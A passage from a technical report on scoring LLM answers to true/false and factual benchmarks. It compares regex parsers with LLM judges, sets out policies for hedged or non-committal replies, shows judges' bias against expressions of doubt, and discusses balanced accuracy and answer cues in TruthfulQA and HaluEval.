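The classifier also needs to see the correct answer. To keep that answer hidden in a true/false test, a tester would have to train a new version on claims and replies alone, with "true", "false", "no answer" and "contradictory" as its outputs.

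### How far parser scores are from readings

*EuroLLM-22B* compares a parser, LLM judges and a human reader on the same replies. Its developers took 100 questions from each of four tests and put them to three models, which gave 1,200 replies. They prompted the models to answer in the form "the answer is X". Three LLM judges marked each reply, and the developers averaged the marks. Each cell below gives the percentage correct according to the parser, the judges and the human reader, in that order. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

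| Test | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-3-32B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84 / 88.7 / 89 | 79 / 84 / 85 | 80 / 80 / 80 |
| MMLU-Pro | 56 / 66.3 / 66 | 59 / 73.7 / 73 | 59 / 61 / 59 |
| GSM8K | 57 / 92.3 / 92 | 59 / 90 / 90 | 82 / 93 / 93 |
| GPQA | 42 / 49.3 / 50 | 54 / 64 / 62 | 46 / 46.3 / 46 |

The judges' scores were always within 2 points of the human reader's, while the parser's were up to 35 points too low. Gemma followed the requested format closely, so the parser read its answers correctly on three of the four tests. The other two models lost points for formatting such as bold or boxed answers.

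Having a human read the replies changed the rankings. On MMLU, the parser put Gemma one point ahead of Qwen, but the human reader put Qwen five points ahead. With 100 questions, a one-point lead is a single reply and means little. The change on MMLU-Pro is harder to dismiss, because the parser scored both models at 59 percent and the human reader put Qwen 14 points ahead.

The report doesn't separate over-credit from under-credit, but its figures allow a reader to work them out. It gives the correlation r between the parser's marks and the human's marks for each model and test. For two sets of right-or-wrong marks,

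r = (b − ph) / √(p(1 − p)h(1 − h))

where p is the share the parser marked correct, h the share the human marked correct, and b the share that both marked correct. For Llama on GSM8K, p = 0.57, h = 0.92 and r = 0.3395. Solving for b gives 0.57, the same as p, so the human accepted every reply that the parser had credited. Over-credit was zero and under-credit was 35 points. The same calculation gives zero over-credit for all twelve combinations of model and test. In total, the parser missed 128 correct answers in 1,200 replies and wrongly credited none.

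Hasan and Lwowski found the opposite on MMAD, where the fallback guessed. One weakness of the *EuroLLM-22B* comparison is that both the human and the judges knew the correct answer, so they may have shared a tendency to find it in unclear replies.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *EuroLLM-22B*, measured the gap for many more models. They instructed each model to end its reply with a line of the form "Final answer: X". On TruthfulQA, the parser found an answer in every reply from most models, but it failed on 66.3 percent of replies from EuroLLM-1.7B and 98.3 percent from the smallest model, SmolLM-2 with 135 million parameters. The next table compares six other models' TruthfulQA scores from parsing with those from Nemotron's marks, and its last two columns split the difference by cause.

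| Model | No answer found (%) | Change in score (points) | From missing answers | From faulty matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 3B | 16.9 | −15.9 | −8.7 | −7.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.3 | −22.8 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.0 | −10.0 | 0.0 | −10.0 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.0 | −10.3 | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.0 | −5.8 | 0.0 | −5.8 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.0 | +0.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 |

A low non-compliance rate does not guarantee an accurate score. The parser took whatever followed "Final answer:" and required an exact match with the correct letter, so it could mark a correct answer wrong if the reply included extra words after the marker. Qwen-3 32B lost 27.9 points on MMLU in this way, although the parser failed to find an answer in only 0.1 percent of its replies. On average across the multiple-choice tests, it fell about 18 places among the 36 models.

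A third comparison covers questions with longer answers. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, put 406 questions about Indian financial regulation to twelve models and scored the replies in two ways. The strict method looked for matching text or numbers, and the other used an LLM judge, phi4-mini, from a different model family than any of the twelve. Strict scores ranged from 75.1 to 89.7 percent, and judge scores from 87.2 to 94.8 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked tenth under the strict method and first under the judge.

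Spearman's ρ measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. Here it was −0.273 (p = 0.39), which means the strict ranking gave no useful indication of the judge's ranking. With only twelve models, a value like this could easily arise by chance, so it doesn't show that the two methods rank models in opposite ways.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89.66 percent under both methods, even though they seem to have disagreed on 56 answers. Pall's figures imply that the judge accepted 28 answers that strict scoring had rejected and rejected 28 that strict scoring had accepted.

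These results may exaggerate the problem for true/false tests. Pall's benchmark includes 62 yes/no questions about whether two passages contradict each other. The strict method scored these by the first word of the reply, and the judge never reviewed them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill came last overall under strict scoring but second on the yes/no questions, with 96.8 percent. Its trouble with strict scoring came from questions that called for longer answers.

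### A parser first and a judge second

A staged pipeline saves money by sending the judge only the replies in which the parser finds no answer. If the parser finds no answer in 20 percent of replies, the judge checks a fifth as many as it would if it checked them all. However, the judge never checks replies that the parser misread.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested such a pipeline, with their classifier as the second stage. On multiple-choice tests, the parser alone marked 88.8 percent of replies correctly, the pipeline 90.5 percent, and the classifier alone 97.7 percent. The pipeline's improvement over the parser was less than a fifth of the classifier's, because most of the parser's errors were in replies where it had found an answer.

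The first stage should therefore accept only replies that are hard to misread, such as the single word "False". For a true/false test, the parser could send the judge any reply that contains more than a bare verdict, such as both labels or a negation. This saves less money because the judge handles more replies, but it removes parsing errors that would otherwise never reach the judge.

Some testers instead have a judge review only the replies that the parser scored as wrong. This can only raise scores, because the judge can add points, sometimes by mistake, but cannot remove points that the parser gave by mistake. Pall calculated scores under this rule to show its effect. All twelve models scored between 94.1 and 98.0 percent, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill rose from last place to a tie for first. When the judge could both add and remove points, the same model tied for seventh.

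### How far to trust a judge

Judges matched people closely in *EuroLLM-22B*, but this does not hold for every judge and task. The multilingual P(True) study tried an LLM judge as well as its series of parsing rules, found that the judge gave too much credit on multiple-choice answers, and went back to exact matching.

In a pilot for Pall's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed 874 replies that strict scoring had rejected. Pall checked 28 of its verdicts by hand and found three errors. In each, Gemini had accepted a reply with sound intermediate steps but a wrong final answer. Twenty-eight verdicts are too few to estimate an error rate, but a judge could make the same mistake on a true/false test when a reply gives correct facts and then draws the wrong conclusion.

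Phi4-mini later reviewed the same 874 replies and agreed with Gemini on 79.9 percent. Pall read 174 replies on which the two models disagreed and sided with Gemini on 56.9 percent and with phi4-mini on the rest. Pall also read 64 replies on which the models agreed and rejected their verdict on about one in nine. Two other people independently labeled 62 of the replies that had divided the models. The kappas among the three readers ranged from 0.65 to 0.74, well below the 0.91 between Hasan and Lwowski's readers. The lower agreement is unsurprising because the models had already disagreed on these replies.

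The wording of the instructions also mattered. Pall ran phi4-mini with three rules for numerical answers. One required an exact match, and the others allowed rounding differences of 0.1 percent and 1 percent. Seven of the twelve models moved by four or more places. A looser rule should accept at least as many answers as a stricter one, yet eleven of the twelve models scored lower with the 1 percent rule than with the exact rule. The judge was evidently not applying the rule as written, and the new wording changed its verdicts in other ways. True/false labels involve no rounding, but a tester should still fix the judge's instructions before comparing models and publish them with the scores.

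A plain percentage of agreement can make a judge look more reliable than it is, just as it can for two human readers. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested BLEURT, an older program that measures how similar two texts are, on two sets of math problems. It agreed with Nemotron on 85.3 percent of replies to the hard AIME 2025 problems and 18.4 percent of replies to the easy ASDiv problems. The models had answered about 14 percent of the AIME problems and 82 percent of the ASDiv problems correctly, so a program that marked every reply wrong would have done about as well as BLEURT on both sets. JudgeLM-7B had nearly the same results, at 85.3 and 18.9 percent.

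The 79.9 percent agreement between Pall's two judges also looks worse once kappa corrects for chance. Gemini accepted 78.4 percent of the replies. Phi4-mini accepted about 90 percent of all the answers that strict scoring had rejected. If it accepted the same share of these 874, then

pₑ = 0.784 × 0.90 + 0.216 × 0.10 = 0.727

κ = (0.799 − 0.727) / (1 − 0.727) = 0.26

The two judges agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, and their kappa is far below the 0.956 in Hasan and Lwowski's MMAD audit.

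A tester should check a judge on replies from the test itself, and report its error rate for each label as well as overall. A judge that is right on 97 percent of all replies could still mislabel most of the "no answer" replies if those are rare.

### The case for strict scoring

Sometimes the format of a reply matters as much as its content. Suppose a company uses a model to check claims, and a program reads each verdict to decide what to publish. If the program can't find the verdict, the model has failed at the job, even if a person would understand the reply. Pall makes this point about DeepSeek-R1-Distill. The judge accepted 93 of the 99 answers that strict scoring had rejected, but software that depended on the strict format would have failed on all 99.

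Strict scoring also has practical advantages over an LLM judge. It costs almost nothing to run, gives the same reply the same score every time, and lets anyone trace a lost point to a particular rule.

The argument is weaker when the test's parser differs from the one the company will use. A model that loses points because a benchmark rejects bold type may work well with software that removes it. The instructions also have to be consistent. Pall's general prompt asked for the answer alone, while the prompt for numerical questions asked models to show their calculations. A model could break one instruction by following the other, and such a failure is weak evidence of whether it can follow a format. *EuroLLM-22B* argues that small differences in formatting should not affect tests of other abilities, and that developers should measure how well models follow formats with tests designed for that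 purpose, such as IFEval.

When unreadable replies get no credit, extraction-based accuracy estimates how often software with the same parser would receive the right answer, which is what matters when choosing a model for an automated system. A study of whether models repeat misconceptions needs semantic agreement instead. A judge's score estimates that agreement but includes the judge's own errors.

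Developers can use both the parser's score and a human reader's score, because the gap between them suggests what to fix. On GSM8K, Llama-3.3-70B scored 57 percent with *EuroLLM-22B*'s parser and 92 percent with a human reader. A better parser or a clearer prompt could recover up to 35 points, while improving the model's mathematics could add at most 8.

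## How should hedged answers be counted?

"This is probably false" and "I can't tell whether this is false" both express doubt, but only the first gives a verdict. A tester has to decide which hedged replies count as verdicts and how many points to give the rest. The second decision alone can change a score by more than 30 percentage points.

### Kinds of hedged reply

The table lists six kinds of reply that people call hedged, with invented examples for the claim "Lightning never strikes the same place twice".

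| Kind of reply | Example | Committed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict with doubt | "This is probably false." | false |
| Partial verdict | "This is true only in some cases." | usually none |
| Answer on both sides | "Some evidence supports this and some counts against it." | none |
| Request for clarification | "Do you mean the same building or the same town?" | none |
| Statement of ignorance | "I don't know." | none |
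| Refusal | "I can't help with questions about lightning." | none |

A hedged answer that gives a verdict still counts as true or false. For example, "I'm not sure, but I think it's false" counts as false, although a hurried reader may stop at "I'm not sure" and record no answer. The doubt is worth recording in a separate column.

Partial verdicts are harder to count. A claim that contains "never" is false if it holds only in some cases, so one reader might record "false". Another might record "none" because the reply doesn't state that the claim is false. A cautious convention is to record "false" only if the reply states an exception outright, as in "Mostly true, but tall buildings get hit many times", and "none" otherwise. Readers need this convention in writing to settle such cases consistently.

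The other four kinds all lack a committed answer, but it helps to count them separately. If several models ask for clarification of the same claim, the claim is probably vague and the tester should rewrite it. A refusal may have more to do with the model's safety training than with its knowledge of lightning.

### Three policies for replies without a verdict

TruthfulQA counts a reply without a verdict as truthful, because such a reply asserts nothing false. Lin and colleagues gave human raters 13 labels for answers, each with a preset score, and treated any score of 0.5 or more as truthful. "I have no comment" scores 1.0. An answer given with some doubt scores 0.8 if true and 0.2 if false, so a false answer still counts as untruthful when hedged. A self-contradictory answer scores 0.49, so it also counts as untruthful.

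If declining to answer counts as truthful, a model that declines every question gets a perfect score for truthfulness. Lin and colleagues therefore rate informativeness separately. "I have no comment" scores 0.1 for informativeness if the question has an answer, and 1.0 if it has none, such as who won an election that hasn't happened yet.

Their results show why answers also need to be rated for informativeness. With the standard prompt, the largest GPT-3 model answered 20.4 percent of the questions truthfully. When instructed to say "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, it was truthful on 58.1 percent. But the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18.2 to 21.4 percent, so most of the improvement came from answers that told the user little or nothing. UnifiedQA, a far smaller model with 60 million parameters, was truthful on 58.0 percent of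 the questions, almost the same as GPT-3 with the second prompt, but only 8.0 percent of its answers were both truthful and informative.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. An LLM judge grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Under the judge's prompt, a hedged reply is correct if it contains the whole answer and nothing that contradicts it. A wrong answer is incorrect even if it begins with "I think" or "it is possible that". "I don't know" and requests for more context count as not attempted. The researchers read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the judge on two.

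One of the prompt's examples would cause trouble in a test of misconceptions. It accepts a reply that gives the names "most people would say" for Barack Obama's daughters and then admits uncertainty. But a model that replies "Most people would say this is true, but I'm not sure" to the lightning claim is describing a popular belief without endorsing it, so its committed answer is "none".

The third policy gives no credit to a reply without a verdict, the same as for a wrong answer. It produces a single number that a model can't raise by staying silent. It also suits a user who has no use for a reply without a verdict. However, it rewards guessing, since a model that guesses on a true/false claim instead of admitting ignorance gains half a point on average.

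### One set of replies under all three policies

An early study of ChatGPT shows how much these policies' results can differ on a true/false task. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to ChatGPT 3.5 and asked whether each was likely to be true. Three of the researchers independently labeled each reply "true", "unsure" or "false", and they used the majority label.

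ChatGPT called 3 of the 20 true headlines true and 4 false, and was unsure about the other 13. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about 2. In the table, c is the number of correct verdicts, i the number of incorrect ones, and n the number of replies without a verdict.

| Policy for "unsure" | Formula | True headlines | False headlines | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | c / (c + i + n) | 15% | 90% | 52.5% |
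| Leave out | c / (c + i) | 43% | 100% | 84% |
| Count as truthful | (c + n) / (c + i + n) | 80% | 100% | 90% |

The same replies can therefore score 52.5, 84 or 90 percent. The 84 percent is especially easy to misread because leaving out the unsure replies removes 13 true headlines but only 2 false ones. Of the 25 headlines that remain, 18 are false, and ChatGPT was good at identifying false headlines. A fallback that recorded "true" for every unsure reply would have produced a score of 85 percent.

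ChatGPT's hedged answers may have been reasonable. DeVerna and colleagues point out that the true headlines were more recent than the false ones, and so less likely to be in its training data. They also found that prompts allowing only "true" or "false" did not make the model more accurate overall.

The policy can also change which model looks better. The next table applies the same formulas to the SimpleQA results of two models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35.0 percent of the questions unattempted, and GPT-4o left 1.0 percent.

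| Policy for "not attempted" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 28.9 | 38.2 |
| Leave out | 44.5 | 38.6 |
| Count as truthful | 63.9 | 39.2 |

GPT-4o leads Claude by 9 points if unattempted questions count as wrong, but trails by 25 if they count as truthful. (The published table gives 38.0 for GPT-4o's middle figure, which doesn't match the table's own percentages.) A single score doesn't show that GPT-4o gave both more correct answers than Claude and far more incorrect ones, 60.8 percent against 36.1.

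### What a combined score rewards

Wei and colleagues also combine two of these measures into one, the F-score. It is the harmonic mean of the share correct among all questions and the share correct among attempted ones:

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

They warn that this score still encourages guessing. Suppose a model has one more question to deal with and a probability q of guessing it correctly. Guessing adds q to c on average and 2 to the denominator, while declining adds only 1 to the denominator. Guessing is therefore better on average when

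q > c / (2c + 2i + n + 1)

A guess raises the expected F-score if its chance of being right is more than about half the current F-score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an F-score of 35.0 percent, would gain from any guess with more than about a 17.5 percent chance of being right. The problem is worse on a true/false test, because a blind guess has a 50 percent chance of being right and half of an F-score can't exceed 50 percent. A model therefore can't raise its expected score by admitting ignorance.

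A penalty for wrong answers can remove this incentive. If a correct answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer costs p points, a guess is worth q − p(1 − q) on average. This is positive only when

q > p / (1 + p)

With a penalty of p = 1 for a wrong answer, a blind true/false guess gains nothing on average, and with a larger penalty it loses points. With p = 9, a model should answer only if it is more than 90 percent sure. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does compared with no verdict, which varies by use.

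A reply without a verdict may do harm. DeVerna and colleagues showed ChatGPT's replies to people in a randomized experiment. Participants who saw an unsure reply about a false headline were 9 percentage points more likely to believe the headline than participants who saw no reply. The experiment included only two such headlines, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result weakens the case for giving unsure replies full credit.

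The most informative report of a true/false test gives the shares of replies that assert the gold label, the wrong label, and neither. Readers can then apply whichever scoring policy fits their purpose. If one headline number is required, semantic agreement is a reasonable choice because it means the same thing for every model. It should appear next to the share of replies that assert either label, so that readers don't mistake a model that often hedges for one that often answers incorrectly.

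### Whether doubt marks the wrong answers

Some testers might want to give hedged verdicts less credit because they think a model hedges when it is guessing. If that is right, hedges should appear mostly on wrong answers. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Wrong with Confidence* with 142 factual questions and five open models: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. They asked each question twice, once in full and once without the detail that identified its subject. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The prompts did not ask for a confidence level, so any doubt in the replies was unprompted.

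Raters sorted each answer into one of three levels by its wording. "Hedged" answers used phrases such as "I think" and "might", "qualified" answers were plain statements or used words like "likely", and "assertive" answers used words such as "definitely". An answer counted as unhedged in this study may therefore still contain a mild qualification.

The models did not hedge 75.3 percent of their wrong answers. This figure ranged from 60.8 percent for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5 percent for Nemotron 3 Super. Models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7 percent of answers) than when they were right (11.1 percent), but the difference was too small to be very useful.

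The researchers measured its usefulness with the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Suppose someone draws one wrong answer and one right answer at random. The AUROC is the chance that the wrong answer has the more doubtful wording, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that wording separates wrong answers from right ones perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than a coin flip. If each answer is simply hedged or unhedged, the formula is short:

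AUROC = 1/2 + (0.247 − 0.111) / 2 = 0.57

Sadi and colleagues obtained 0.56 with all three levels of wording. The value is low because most pairs are ties, and in about two-thirds of them neither answer contains a hedge.

A scoring rule that marked every hedged answer wrong and every unhedged answer right would have made many mistakes, since 36 percent of the hedged answers were correct and 40.2 percent of the unhedged ones were wrong. For a true/false test, this supports scoring "probably false" as "false" and reporting the doubt separately. The evidence comes from open-ended questions and from models that ran with little or no reasoning, so the link between doubt and error may be stronger in other settings.

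Leaving out the subject of a question barely changed the models' wording, though it should have made them less certain. They hedged 27.3 percent of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3 percent of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned that something was missing or stated what the model had assumed. In most other cases where a model detected the problem, it requested clarification or declined to answer, which happened on 33.7 percent of the incomplete questions.

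Those requests make the choice of scoring policy matter again. The table gives the models' combined score on both versions of the questions.

| Policy for replies without an answer | Complete questions (%) | Incomplete questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 59.9 | 31.8 |
| Leave out | 60.9 | 48.0 |
| Count as truthful | 61.5 | 65.5 |

The models nearly always answered complete questions, so the method of counting hedged answers makes almost no difference there, but it changes the score on questions with missing information by 34 points. If requests for clarification count as truthful, the models score higher on questions with missing information than on complete ones.

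### A labeling error that agreement did not reveal

The researchers had to correct their labels to get these figures. Two of them had marked each reply as correct, incorrect or abstained. Under their written rules, a reply that only asked for clarification counted as an abstention. They agreed on 92.5 percent of the 120 factual replies that both labeled (κ = 0.853), which would normally suggest that the labels were reliable.

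Before analyzing the results, Sadi and colleagues checked the labels against the written rules. They found that many replies only asking for the missing information were labeled "incorrect", and a few were labeled "correct". Both raters had marked all 19 such requests among the 120 shared replies as incorrect, so they counted as agreement in kappa.

The researchers then reviewed all 468 factual replies that contained the language of clarification or refusal, and relabeled 247 as abstentions. Of these, 238 were replies to incomplete questions and 9 to complete ones. A reply that asked for clarification but also offered an answer kept its original label. Claude helped flag the replies for review, and the researchers published the original label of every reply they changed so others can check the decisions. They had already released an earlier version of the study with figures based on the old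 labels.

Of the 251 abstentions in the corrected data, 247 originally had a different label. The other four were replies that reached the length limit and contained no text, so the raters had apparently never used the "abstained" label for a reply that contained words. If the 238 requests had stayed in the "incorrect" category, the error rate on incomplete questions would have been about 68 percent instead of 52 percent.

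Counting how often each rater used each label would have exposed the problem, since an unused label is a warning sign. Before rating begins, testers can also give raters a few invented replies whose correct label is obvious from the rules, such as a bare request for clarification.

Hedging was difficult to label. When the raters first sorted the wording into three levels, their agreement reached a kappa of only 0.498. They reread the definitions, labeled the wording again, and agreed on all 359 replies they shared. Perfect agreement on something as subtle as doubt may mean that they had begun to look for particular words, such as "might". That would make the labels repeatable, but the raters could miss doubt phrased in other ways.

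### How LLM judges treat hedges

An LLM judge can mislabel a hedged reply even when the rules are clear. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a set of replies for testing whether expressions of doubt or confidence change a judge's verdict. Its question-answering part has 2,000 replies to factual questions, with human verdicts on each. GPT-4o rewrote the replies to include phrases such as "I'm not sure", and people checked that the results read naturally. The rewrites kept each reply's answer the same, so the verdicts should not have changed.

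The table shows how often five judges agreed with the human verdict on GPT-4's replies, before and after doubt was added to them. The judges could see the reference answer.

| Judge | Correct replies, plain (%) | Correct replies, with doubt (%) | Incorrect replies, plain (%) | Incorrect replies, with doubt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 46.8 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 67.9 | 76.2 |
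| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 | 85.3 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 | 91.7 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 82.1 | 88.6 |

Four of the five judges rejected more replies, both correct and incorrect, when the replies expressed doubt. This lowered their accuracy on correct replies and raised it on incorrect ones, so a tester who checked a judge only on incorrect replies would think that hedging had improved it. GPT-4-turbo rejected slightly fewer hedged replies than plain ones. Human judges' accuracy hardly changed, from 87.3 percent on plain replies to 87.0 percent on hedged ones, although they read only 100 of each.

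Expressions of confidence had much less effect than expressions of doubt. On the same correct replies, phrases such as "I am confident that" lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 19 points for doubt. Changes to the judges' instructions reduced the problem but did not solve it.

How much this lowers a model's score depends on how often the model hedges. If a model hedges 11 percent of its correct answers, the rate Sadi and colleagues found, a judge with GPT-4o's bias would wrongly reject about 2 percent of all its correct answers because of the hedges. If a model hedged half of its correct answers, the judge would wrongly reject between 9 and 10 percent of them all for this reason, and would rank the model below an equally accurate one that hedged less.

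The same kind of error had appeared in TruthfulQA, where Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to mark answers as true or false. The model tended to misjudge answers with qualifications. For instance, it marked as false a correct reply that the effect of swallowing powdered glass depends on particle size.

More recently, *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) used LLM judges to rate the severity of errors in replies from 21 open models, from 0 for a correct reply to 4 for a major fabrication. An expert reviewed 340 replies that the judges had rated 2, a "moderate error", and found that 114 (33.5 percent) deserved a 0 or 0.5. The judges repeatedly mistook caveats around a correct answer for uncertainty. They also marked down correct answers that used an unexpected synonym or a different degree of rounding. Wang doesn't count the caveat cases separately, so the study confirms that judges still make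 this mistake but doesn't show how often.

Judges can also be too generous to replies that give no answer. Gulaya (2026), in *Beyond Recall*, asked models to predict how historical figures had behaved and had five LLM judges rate the predictions from 1 to 5. The instructions reserved 1 for replies that refused or were "off-base". In a sample of 192 refusals, 9.4 percent nevertheless averaged 2 or more, and 3.1 percent averaged 3 or more.

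More elaborate refusals received higher ratings. In a larger set of replies, 26.3 percent of refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 were rated 2 or higher, compared with 14.3 percent of those by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Gulaya explains that Sonnet often described some plausible behavior before declining to make a prediction, and that the judges gave it credit for the description. But Gulaya identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot confirm", so some of these replies may have gone on to make a real prediction and earned their rating. Gulaya, who also develops the personalization tool that the study evaluates, argues that the generous ratings make the tool's measured benefit an underestimate.

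Testers can check a judge for both kinds of error before relying on it. To look for a bias against doubt, they can add "I'm not sure, but" to the start of plain verdicts that the judge labels correctly and see whether any labels change. To look for undeserved credit, they can add a few accurate facts about lightning to "I cannot confirm this". The facts must not settle the claim. "Lightning is hotter than the surface of the sun" would work, but a careful reader could fairly take a reply that included "Tall buildings get hit many times a year" to mean "false".

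## When does a scoring error look like understanding?

An error in the scoring program can give a model a high score on a true/false test, which people often read as a sign that the model understands the claims. Suppose 80 of a test's 100 claims are true, and a model replies to every claim, "There are good arguments on both sides." The parser finds no answer, so the fallback records "true" each time. The model scores 80 percent, although its semantic agreement is zero because it never gave a verdict.

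A model that replied "true" to every claim would also score 80 percent. The parser would make no mistakes and semantic agreement would be 80 percent too, but the model would have shown no ability to tell true claims from false ones. Reading the replies can rule out parsing errors as the explanation of a high score, but not a tendency to reply "true" whatever the claim.

### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on true claims and the accuracy on false claims:

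balanced accuracy = [P(e = true | y = true) + P(e = false | y = false)] / 2

P(e = true | y = true) is the share of true claims for which the program records "true", and the other term is the same share for false claims. In the example, the program is right on all the true claims and none of the false ones, so balanced accuracy is (1 + 0) / 2 = 50 percent.

Balanced accuracy is 50 percent whenever the extracted answers are unrelated to whether the claims are true. Suppose the program records "true" for a share r of the replies to both true and false claims, and "false" for the rest. Accuracy is then r on true claims and 1 − r on false ones, so the average is one half for any r. If the fallback records "none" instead of a label, a model that never commits to an answer gets a balanced accuracy of zero. A score below 50 percent can therefore mean that the program couldn't read many of the replies,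 rather than that the model tended to call true claims false and false claims true.

*Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) used this measure because most of the claims in its test were false. The researchers asked three sizes of Google's PaLM-2 model about claims that journalists had fact-checked, 1,710 of them true and 12,515 false. A model that always answered "no" would have been right on 88 percent of them. Each prompt gave the date and country, asked "Is it true that" followed by the claim, and requested a one-word answer, yes or no.

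| PaLM-2 size | True claims (%) | False claims (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Plain accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XXS | 5 | 96 | 51 | 85 |
| S | 67 | 77 | 72 | 76 |
| L | 83 | 77 | 80 | 78 |

The last column is calculated from the two accuracy rates and the number of claims of each kind. The smallest model answered "no" to nearly every claim. It would rank first by plain accuracy, but it ranks last by balanced accuracy, barely above guessing.

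Bashlovkina and colleagues discarded the replies that their parser couldn't read, which were 2 percent of the smallest model's replies and 0.03 percent of the largest model's. Even 2 percent can matter, because the test has so few true claims that balanced accuracy gives each one about seven times the weight of a false claim. If all of the smallest model's discarded replies, about 285, had been to true claims, the researchers would have discarded a sixth of the replies that determine half of its score. Testers who discard replies should therefore report how many were to true claims and how many were to false ones.

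### Non-committal replies that differ by label

Balanced accuracy doesn't help when the wording of non-committal replies varies with the gold label. Suppose a model never gives a verdict, but 70 percent of its replies to false claims contain "no evidence" or "not", as in "I know of no evidence either way." Only 30 percent of its replies to true claims contain these words. A parser that records "false" when it finds them, and "true" otherwise, will be right on 70 percent of the true claims and 70 percent of the false ones. In general, if the words appear in a share f of the replies to false claims and a share t of the replies to true ones,

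balanced accuracy = 1/2 + (f − t) / 2

The score beats chance whenever f is larger than t, even if no reply asserts anything.

Such a difference could be evidence of knowledge. A careful person who knows that a rumor lacks support might say "I've seen no evidence for that" without calling it false, and a model might do the same. Research on hedging gives this idea some indirect support. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of conflicts between sources of knowledge, found that when two models used phrases such as "as far as I know", their statements were less accurate when they expressed less certainty. However, one of the models used no hedging word in 67 percent of its answers, and hedges were only a weak sign of error in Sadi and colleagues' study.

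But the wording of the claims could also produce the difference. False claims in a test of misconceptions may use sweeping words such as "never" more often than true ones, and a model may respond cautiously to such words whatever the subject. A reply may also contain "not" only because it repeats a claim containing "not". And if the tester chose the keywords after looking at the gold labels, some of the match may be luck, which the tester could check by trying the same keywords on new claims.

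Even if the wording of the replies comes from knowledge, the model still hasn't said whether the claims are true. Someone who asks about a rumor and reads "I know of no evidence either way" hasn't learned that the rumor is false. In this example, a keyword rule predicted the gold label for 70 percent of the claims, but the model didn't give a verdict on any of them. These two findings should be reported in separate columns.

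### Cues in the test itself

Cues can also be present before the model writes anything. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined a version of TruthfulQA with 790 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. They trained a simple classifier to pick the correct answers without seeing the questions. It used six features of each answer: the number of negations, whether it opened with a negation, the rate of hedging words, word count, average word length, and how often words were repeated.

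This classifier was 68.9 percent accurate on answers it had not trained on, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Without the count of negations, its accuracy fell to 62.5 percent. Balanced accuracy can't correct for this, because the test already has equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

Namjoo and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the role of negation. TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions, so the correct answer is often a denial, and a model's denial may reflect understanding. Some other tests have cues that the subject matter does not explain. In HaluEval QA, which tests whether a model can recognize made-up answers, the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. The same six features separate the two kinds of answer almost perfectly (AUROC 0.973).

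The researchers then removed the TruthfulQA questions that contributed most to the pattern. On the remaining 476, the six-feature classifier was 52.2 percent accurate. They also wrote 131 questions with the cues reversed, so that the false answers contained the negations and hedges. The six-feature classifier got all of them wrong. A stronger classifier, which used the internal representations of Llama-3.2-3B, got 26.7 percent of them right after training on the full set and 45.0 percent after training on the cleaned one. On 131 questions with naturally written answers, the two versions did about equally well (63.4 and 61.1 percent), so the cues probably explain much of the difference on the reversed set.

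This is good evidence that a classifier trained on TruthfulQA learns its cues, but weaker evidence about language models that only take the test, since they may not use the cues. Fourteen models ranked in a similar order on the full and cleaned sets (Spearman's ρ = 0.915). This suggests that the cues don't determine most comparisons between models, although they could raise every model's score.

When a test presents one claim at a time, the cue would have to be in the claim. Namjoo and colleagues cite earlier research on FEVER, a large set of claims for fact-checking, which found that a claim's text alone helped predict its label. Negation was again the strongest cue.

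### Gains that come from easier parsing

A scoring error can also make a model seem to improve. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) studied whether terse language saves money without lowering accuracy. They tested eight models on five sets of questions, at five levels of compression. In one condition they removed words from the question, and in the other they kept the question intact and told the model to reply tersely. At the mildest level, the model had to write without articles, conjunctions or prepositions. The program counted a reply as wrong if the parser found no answer in it.

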